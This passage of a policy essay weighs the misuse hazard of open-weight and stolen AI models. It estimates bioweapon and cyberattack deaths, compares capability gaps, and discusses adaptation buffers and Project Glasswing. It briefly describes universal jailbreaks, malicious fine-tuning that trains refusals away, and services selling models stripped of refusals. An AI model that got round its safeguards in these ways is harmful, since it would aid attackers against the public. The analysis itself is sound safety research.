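In the same post, Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world that has no such open models and good safeguards on closed ones. The estimate relies on COVID-19's death toll of about 30 million and on the open models raising the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

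An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to be much worse than COVID-19. With an added chance of 0.15%, for example, it would have to kill about 67 million people. Greenblatt says that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected toll, and that one attack might inspire others. These effects could explain the difference, but the post does not show the calculation, so the higher figure rests on a judgement about the worst cases.

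Two other estimates help to check the result.

| Estimate | Event | Rise in annual chance | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points | About 100,000 |
| Righetti | Epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, started by one person or a very small group | From 0.15% to 1.0% | About 12,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | From 0.3% to 1.5% | Not estimated |

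The last row applies if AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, years earlier than most of the experts expected.

Much of the disagreement is about how deadly an epidemic would be. Righetti's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic, far fewer than Greenblatt assumes. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths a year with AI assistance is 1,200 to 305,000, and Greenblatt's figure is well inside it. All three estimates imply that a capability of this kind could kill thousands of people a year in expectation, though they differ on the number.

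A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that hardly any terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for plots that would do a lot of damage with few resources, and nobody has carried out the many ideas it produced. Righetti lists several reasons for this restraint: terrorists often want attention more than deaths, an infectious disease may kill their own supporters, and many prefer simple methods that have worked before. Al Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

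Greenblatt agrees that the scarcity of such people greatly reduces the risk, but replies that it is hard to rule out a few slightly competent attempts with confidence, and that a few are enough to produce probabilities this low. Righetti's numbers support this reply. Righetti puts the annual chance of an epidemic with AI assistance at about 1% and assumes that about one release in five causes an epidemic, which implies one successful release about every 20 years. Even if that estimate were right, decades without an attack would be quite likely, so the lack of attacks so far is only weak evidence against it. The work was also too difficult during that time for most of the people who might have wanted to do it. Some experts told Righetti that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible.

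The share of people who attempt an attack could also change while the weights stay the same. Greenblatt worries that a few widely reported incidents might lead others to imitate them, as has happened with mass shootings. Attacks could become more damaging if researchers design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public.

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is for a model that anyone can download. The post weighs those deaths against the benefits of open release, most of which a theft would not bring. A stolen model might stay inside one intelligence service, where few terrorists could reach it. If the copy had a 10% chance of becoming public, and no equally capable model was already available, the expected toll would be about 10,000 deaths a year. But that chance may grow over time, as more people gain access to the copy or another thief takes it. Once the weights are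 public, the hazard continues every year until defences improve or equally dangerous models become available anyway.

### Models that never had a dangerous capability

If a model adds nothing to an attacker's chance of success, its misuse hazard is close to zero no matter how many people can run it. This is probably true of many older models when it comes to biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two early tests. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams with and without language models produced attack plans of similar quality.

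The evidence on models from mid-2025 is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to steps in making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had more than doubled the success rate or cut it to a quarter. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

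The benefit of AI was much clearer in work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most participants in a follow-up survey slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the trial's results. They also expected the likelihood of an outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five.

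People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, so they may gain more from the same model. A newer model can also fall short of the threshold. In a November 2026 trial run by the developers of the Beam model, novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave them material help, though the trial was small and one participant's result differed sharply from the rest.

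A developer therefore cannot judge the misuse hazard from a model's age. A 2023 model that could not help with an attack will usually remain a low risk. Later training might improve it, but someone with the skill to improve it that much would do better to start with a stronger public model. A recent model that did help people in tests, or came close, can become more dangerous over time as chips get cheaper and new techniques appear. The developer also has to judge each kind of attack separately, since a model that is no use to a bioterrorist may still be very useful to an extortion gang.

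## What changes when an equally capable model can be downloaded

An extortion gang that can download a model good enough for its attacks gains nothing by stealing an equally capable one. The weights would be just as dangerous if stolen, but guarding them would no longer keep the capability from the gang. A developer deciding what to guard therefore needs to know the marginal hazard, which is how much a set of weights adds to the misuse hazard from models attackers can already obtain.

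### How a public model changes the calculation

In the earlier example, 10,000 people could run a model that added 10 percentage points to a biological attack's chance of success, which led to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that model was stolen, and another developer then publishes one that adds 8 points. If 100,000 people can run the public model, including the original 10,000, it causes 80,000 expected deaths a year on the same assumptions. The stolen model gives the original group only 2 more points, which adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. Guarding its weights now prevents a fifth as many deaths as before, even though the total danger is much greater.

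The marginal hazard *M* follows from the earlier formula, with the public model's contribution *p*₀ subtracted:

*M* = *N* × *q* × (*p* − *p*₀) × *D*

The marginal hazard is zero if the public model helps attackers at least as much as the stolen one, but if it helps slightly less, the hazard depends heavily on how many people get the stolen copy. In the example, a leak that let all 100,000 people run the stolen model would add 20,000 deaths instead of 2,000.

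Only models that attackers can use count towards *p*₀, so a model that a Chinese company keeps private doesn't count for a gang without access to it. Closed models count partly, if people can get around their safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can fix a jailbreak in a closed model, so this access may not last.

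### The gap in cyberattacks

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months on general tests, but the marginal hazard depends on the gap in each dangerous skill. Researchers have measured that gap best for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models released earlier.

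The institute gave each model 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

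AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyberattacks even at its release. Based on both sets of tests, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

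The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. They are also weak evidence of how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network that July, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole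 attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

Epoch AI measures the gap with the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its Capabilities Index. The June version, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Epoch AI adjusts for tasks that no model could solve. On one benchmark, it treats 65% as the maximum score because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack.

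By October, the best open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

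This lag is closer to the AI Security Institute's than it looks, because the two were measured from different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, while the institute counted from each open-weight model's release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, models with similar scores were only four to five months old. A third group, Lyptus Research, estimates that open models are about 5.7 months behind on a set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

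Results on long, multi-stage attacks show how quickly the gap between closed and downloadable models can start to close. According to the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of its long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, still completed none, but Kimi K3 completed its first in July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once.

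### The thinner evidence for biology

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and nobody appears to have published an equally detailed comparison for biology. The closest is a test of GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, and that it refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. The report gives no scores, so the gap can't be estimated from it more precisely than "a few months".

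CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test did not check whether the answers were correct. A model's willingness to answer also matters little once a thief has the weights and can train the refusals away.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison in which a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to one question about preparing clinical samples. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85%, Claude Opus 5 got 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Kimi K3 also got 75% when set to a lower level of effort. The results suggest that open-weight models can do well on legitimate laboratory questions, but one harmless question is weak evidence of whether they could help someone make a virus.

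OpenAI used a more suitable method in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as a capable attacker could, by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The result is more than a year old, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since.

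The nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest flagship model with some of its safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. That was only about three points above GPT-6 Astra's score, and the new model did worse than earlier ones on some other biology tests. If closed models are improving slowly in biology, open-weight models could catch up there sooner than in cyberattacks. To find out, someone would have to give the best open-weight models the same dangerous training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss and then run them on SecureBio's tests.

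Even if an open-weight model matched a closed model's scores on biosecurity benchmarks, that would not establish how much help either gives an attacker. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between such benchmarks and estimates of real-world risk. In the small Beam trial, the open-weight model Kimi K3 gave novices no material help with planning a virus reconstruction. If that result holds more widely, people cannot yet download this kind of help, and a closed model that provides it would have a high marginal hazard. Until better comparisons exist, a developer whose model performs strongly in virology has little basis for treating it as less hazardous because open-weight models are available.

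### What counts as an equal model

Two models can have similar general scores and differ greatly in one dangerous skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 almost matched Mythos Preview in mathematics and science but was far behind it in hacking.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
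| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Writing exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The mathematics and science tests had become too easy to distinguish the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is useful only for a limited period, so nobody can track the gap between open and closed models over the years with one fixed set of tests. A developer that keeps using old tests will eventually find that all models score about the same.

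A general score can also make an open-weight model look less dangerous than it is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 at cyberattacks. Kimi K3, however, is weaker at cyberattacks than its general score suggests. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The Decoder connects the weak result to allegations that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. This is plausible, because a model trained on the outputs of a closed model that refuses to write exploits would learn general programming but little about attacks.

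Even "hacking" is too broad a category, so Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but its advantage at finding flaws was harder to establish. An attacker who needs help writing exploits could therefore gain much more from stealing such a model than one who only needs help finding flaws.

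Filtered training data can hide a gap in the same way. An open-weight model whose developer removed virology papers might match a closed model in chemistry and general biology but be much less useful for making a virus. Malicious fine-tuning can help show whether an attacker could easily restore the missing knowledge.

The comparison also has to use the version of the closed model that a thief could make. When CAISI tested the capabilities of American models, it switched off their outer safeguards but left their trained refusals in place. Any refusals would have lowered the models' scores and made the gap look smaller. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without either kind of biological safeguard, which is much closer to what a thief could make.

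The importance of reliability also depends on the target. If Kimi K3 succeeds in one run out of ten and each run is independent, an attacker needs about 12 runs for the same chance of success that the best closed model has in one. That is a small obstacle if failed attempts cost a few dollars and nobody notices them, but in a network with active defenders, the first failure may end the attack. Results also depend on how much computing the model can use. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had 10 million. A test with a small token limit may therefore miss abilities that a patient attacker could use.

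Finally, an equally capable public model may be too large for many attackers to run. According to Forkast (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 175 of the gaming cards described earlier, and GLM-5.3 would fill 20. If the only public model that matched a small closed model were as large as Kimi K3, stealing the small one would still let more people run a model that capable.

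### When developers cite one another

If every developer judges its release only by the danger it adds to what is already public, the total danger can rise steadily even though each release adds little. Suppose the best public model adds 10 percentage points to an attack's chance of success. One developer publishes a model that adds 12, arguing that 2 more points make little difference. The next publishes one that adds 14 and compares it with the model that adds 12. After ten such releases, the best public model adds 30 points, although each release raised the figure by only 2.

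OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss shows how successive open releases could begin to raise the level of risk that developers accept. OpenAI based the decision partly on a comparison with existing open-weight models, and gpt-oss then became part of the comparison for the next developer. But OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, which was below the company's own "High" threshold for biological risk. Unlike a comparison with the latest public model, a threshold of this kind can stop the rise because it does not move when other companies release something more dangerous.

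But one developer's secrecy cannot prevent the rise. Once Z.ai has published a model, criminals can use it even if OpenAI guards an equally capable one. The money OpenAI spends on guarding its model against misuse would do more good protecting a newer model that has no public equal.

This reply is convincing for old weights that others have already matched, but weaker for a developer about to publish something new. A new release that is even slightly more dangerous raises the baseline for the next developer, and may put commercial pressure on competitors to publish. Releasing weights that are no better than public models at any dangerous task doesn't raise that baseline, however many times it happens.

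Measurements are imprecise, so a developer may declare its model equal to a public one because tests found no statistically significant difference, even though its model is somewhat more dangerous. Repeated small errors in this direction would produce the steady rise that the objection describes. Requiring the public model to score clearly higher would leave a margin for error, and comparing each decision with a fixed limit would catch the errors that still accumulate.

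Stopping the rise altogether requires rules that also cover open-weight developers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks covers some closed models but reportedly no open ones so far. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks companies should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that open models also help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

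### If rivals stop publishing

The marginal hazard of a closed model falls only if someone publishes a model that matches it. Chinese companies were still publishing such models in November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there are signs of caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with selected security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence.

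The two-week delay did not make the published model safe. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their figures, because attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The delay also made little difference to a lag of about six months. Still, a company that has delayed one release for safety reasons might later withhold a more dangerous model, or its government might tell it to.

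If publishing stopped, the models already published would stay available, so the closed models they had matched would still have little marginal hazard, while newer closed models would keep theirs. With a steady lag of 6 to 7 months, a downloadable model would match a closed model that was new in mid-October 2026 at cyberattacks by about April or May 2027. If nobody published anything better than GLM-5.3, that might not happen for years. People could still improve GLM-5.3 with further training and better tools, but probably more slowly than a new generation of models would.

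A developer should wait until a suitable public model exists and has passed the relevant tests before lowering security meant to prevent misuse. Some rules already require an equally capable model to be public before protection can end. If a developer lowers security based on a forecast instead, the expected model may never be released, and a thief may already have the weights by the time the developer finds out.

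Companies could also keep publishing model weights but leave out the dangerous skills, by filtering training data or withholding the models that are best at cyberattacks. Open-weight models would then stay only a few months behind on general benchmarks, as they are now, while the gap in cyberattack or virology skills grew. A developer that watched only the general scores would stop guarding its weights even as it became harder to find the same dangerous skills in an open-weight model.

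## How long defences take to catch up with a dangerous capability

Once criminals can download a dangerous model, the harm they can do depends on how well their targets have prepared. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare, which runs from when a capability first appears at the frontier until it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

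The buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish preparing before it ends. Suppose an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level seven months after the first closed model did. Hospitals that need four months to prepare will be ready with three months to spare, but those that need three years will be vulnerable for 29 months. Weight security matters because a thief who publishes a stolen model ends the buffer that day.

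### Temporary delay or permanent restriction

Toner is replying to a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers. The case for doing this indefinitely is that some people will attempt attacks, a single attack could kill thousands or even millions, and society cannot reliably prevent one. As long as all of that holds, it is never safe for the capability to become available.

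Toner accepts that the danger is real but doubts that anyone can contain it for long. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some. A permanent ban on a fixed level of AI capability would lead to similar surveillance of ordinary computers.

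In practice the two positions overlap, because both favour guarding a dangerous new model. Toner supports limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of only a year or two. Forecasting a capability also gives defenders more time.

The two approaches differ over what to do if the delay runs out before the defences are ready. Toner's approach leaves people at risk in that case, and Toner concedes that it could fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. The alternative requires every capable developer in every country to keep its weights private, which Chinese companies are not doing. One American company can extend the delay by guarding its own weights, but cannot make it permanent.

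### Three places to interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues sort defences by where they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to attempt one, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if one succeeds. Against terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, for example, governments could agree to track and prosecute them across borders, utilities could use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and hospitals could install backup power. In the formula for misuse hazard, these measures lower the share of people who attempt an attack, the chance of success and the damage.

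Backup power helps no matter which flaw the attacker used or which model found it, so remedies like this are useful even against capabilities that nobody has predicted. However, someone has to pay for them in advance, and societies can be slow to act even on a danger they understand. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures to reduce smoking took decades after its harms were widely known.

### From finding a software flaw to installing the fix

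In cybersecurity, a defence is often a patch, a change to a program that removes a flaw. Someone has to find the flaw, the program's maintainers have to write the patch, and users have to install it.

AI has made finding a flaw, the first step, fast and cheap. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in WordPress that let attackers run their own code on a website without logging in. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of websites. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

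Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that patches for serious flaws found by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took an average of two weeks to write. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

Installing the patch can be the slowest step. WordPress released its patches on July 17 and, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), forced automatic updates on affected versions. But the hosting company Falcon Internet reports that about 18% of the affected sites that the security company Defiant had checked were still unpatched in mid-August. Automatic updates can fail without anyone noticing, and some hosts turn them off. If that share held for all affected sites, tens of millions were still open to attack after four weeks. WordPress is a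 favourable case, because many products cannot force an update.

Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw before users update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. In October 2026, attackers started even earlier, trying to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, four days before patches were available (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

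The PHP flaws did less damage than many feared, largely because they were hard to exploit. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones by October 22 (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks succeeded, though not on a mass scale, and the threat-tracking site OffSeq lists Palo Alto Networks devices among those compromised.

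Some systems may never receive a fix. The security practitioner Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, network storage and office appliances. Sources disagree about whether older PHP versions were patched. OffSeq lists emergency patches for versions 7.4 to 8.1, while Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* shows no official release for 8.1 and older. Even if a patch exists, an old router's maker has to include it in an update and the owner has to install it. Sanabria considers such devices low-risk if untrusted networks cannot reach them. Isolating an office appliance in this way is practical, but isolating a router is harder because it connects directly to the internet.

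### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer. It considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to organisations that could use it to fix their own software. The first participants in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, launch announcement, April 7, 2026). About 50 partners had access at first. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

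In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Fixing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Businesses patched their own code faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

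The open-source backlog kept growing. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on November 2. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. It probably omits many fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, but most of the findings would still be open even if the true number of fixes were several times higher.

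VulnCheck also doubts that the findings matter much to attackers, who had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers could use them. The quality of the reports varies. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated serious, and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

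The buffer lasted for most of 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Uren (2026) was more pessimistic that month, arguing that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Tests that AISI and others published in July did not support that argument. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32.2% overall at cyberattacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

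By October, GLM-5.3 was only five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Moonshot's next model might have closed the gap, but *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. As of early December, almost eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, no published test shows an open-weight model matching it at cyberattacks.

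Eight months gave well-staffed companies time to fix a great deal, but volunteers needed longer to work through thousands of reports. It is unclear how much harm the restricted release prevented. Epoch AI reports the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its launch is weak evidence about what would have happened if criminals could have downloaded Mythos Preview.

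### Could criminals afford to run it?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight Mythos would be less dangerous than many people feared. Besides the weights, an attacker would need software that gives the model suitable tools, and many chips to run it. Lambert guesses that a model of this kind has about 8 trillion weights and would need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. Far more people could download such a model than could run it, so its release would make the best attackers more dangerous but not most amateurs.

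The cost would rule out most individuals but not an organised gang, since a single $1 million ransom would pay for 100 days of chip rental. An attacker may not need to rent the chips directly, either, because a company can host an open-weight model for many customers and charge each for what they use. The links accompanying Lambert's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) include two services that sell access to models with their refusals removed. A stolen model that stayed private would be harder to rent this way, so Lambert's argument applies better to a theft than to a public release.

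Later models also need fewer chips for the same work. GLM-5.3 is almost as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, with a twenty-fifth of the weights Lambert guessed Mythos has. Lambert had half expected this, because coding skill accounts for much of hacking ability and developers can train that skill on public code. Size and running cost therefore limit who can use a dangerous model mainly in its first year or so. This lengthens the adaptation buffer, but defenders still need to build defences.

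### Why biological defences take longer

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but biological defences depend on factories, laboratories and people's cooperation. They work at three points: before an attacker has the materials, when the first people fall ill, and during the epidemic.

The earliest defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker could use to build a virus. The seller compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This is probably the quickest of the three defences to introduce, because it mainly needs software, staff and a legal requirement. But an attacker needs only one seller that does not screen, so a rule in one country is not enough. Screening also does not stop someone who has a machine for making DNA.

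If an attacker releases a virus, the next defence is to detect it early. When infections double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks sooner means only a sixteenth as many people have caught the virus when the response begins. Toner recommends expanding disease monitoring and stockpiling protective equipment, which people could use immediately against a new virus.

Vaccines take the longest. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses for most of the world took more than another year. Large government spending and earlier research on related viruses helped make this unusually fast.

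In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, as evidence that biological defence takes several years even in the best case. Amodei worries that capable models may let attackers quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. The history of COVID-19 vaccines supports the claim about defence, but the speed of attack is less certain, because in the laboratory trial from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core steps of making a virus. Amodei presents the imbalance between attack and defence as something to test before models are released.

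Governments could do some of the slow work before an attack. Toner suggests developing vaccines that work against many viruses, such as a universal flu vaccine, and building factories that can expand production quickly. That work would have to fit into the adaptation buffer, which may already be running out. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known viruses had already begun. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model for which it could not rule out significant help with biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, expected other developers to follow within months. By mid-2026, an open-weight model was only a few months behind the best closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web. If such models give real help, the buffer will have lasted one to two years, less time than it takes to develop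 a new kind of vaccine and build the factories for it.

### Which hazards have an end date

The cyber hazard from a given set of weights should fall most for software that its makers maintain and its users update. If defenders search their code with an equal or better model and fix what they find, an old stolen model has fewer flaws left to exploit. Large companies could take a year or two to do this, judging by the first months of Project Glasswing. Volunteer projects will take longer unless someone pays for the work. Some hazard will remain, because no search finds every flaw and attackers can improve the old model with new tools.

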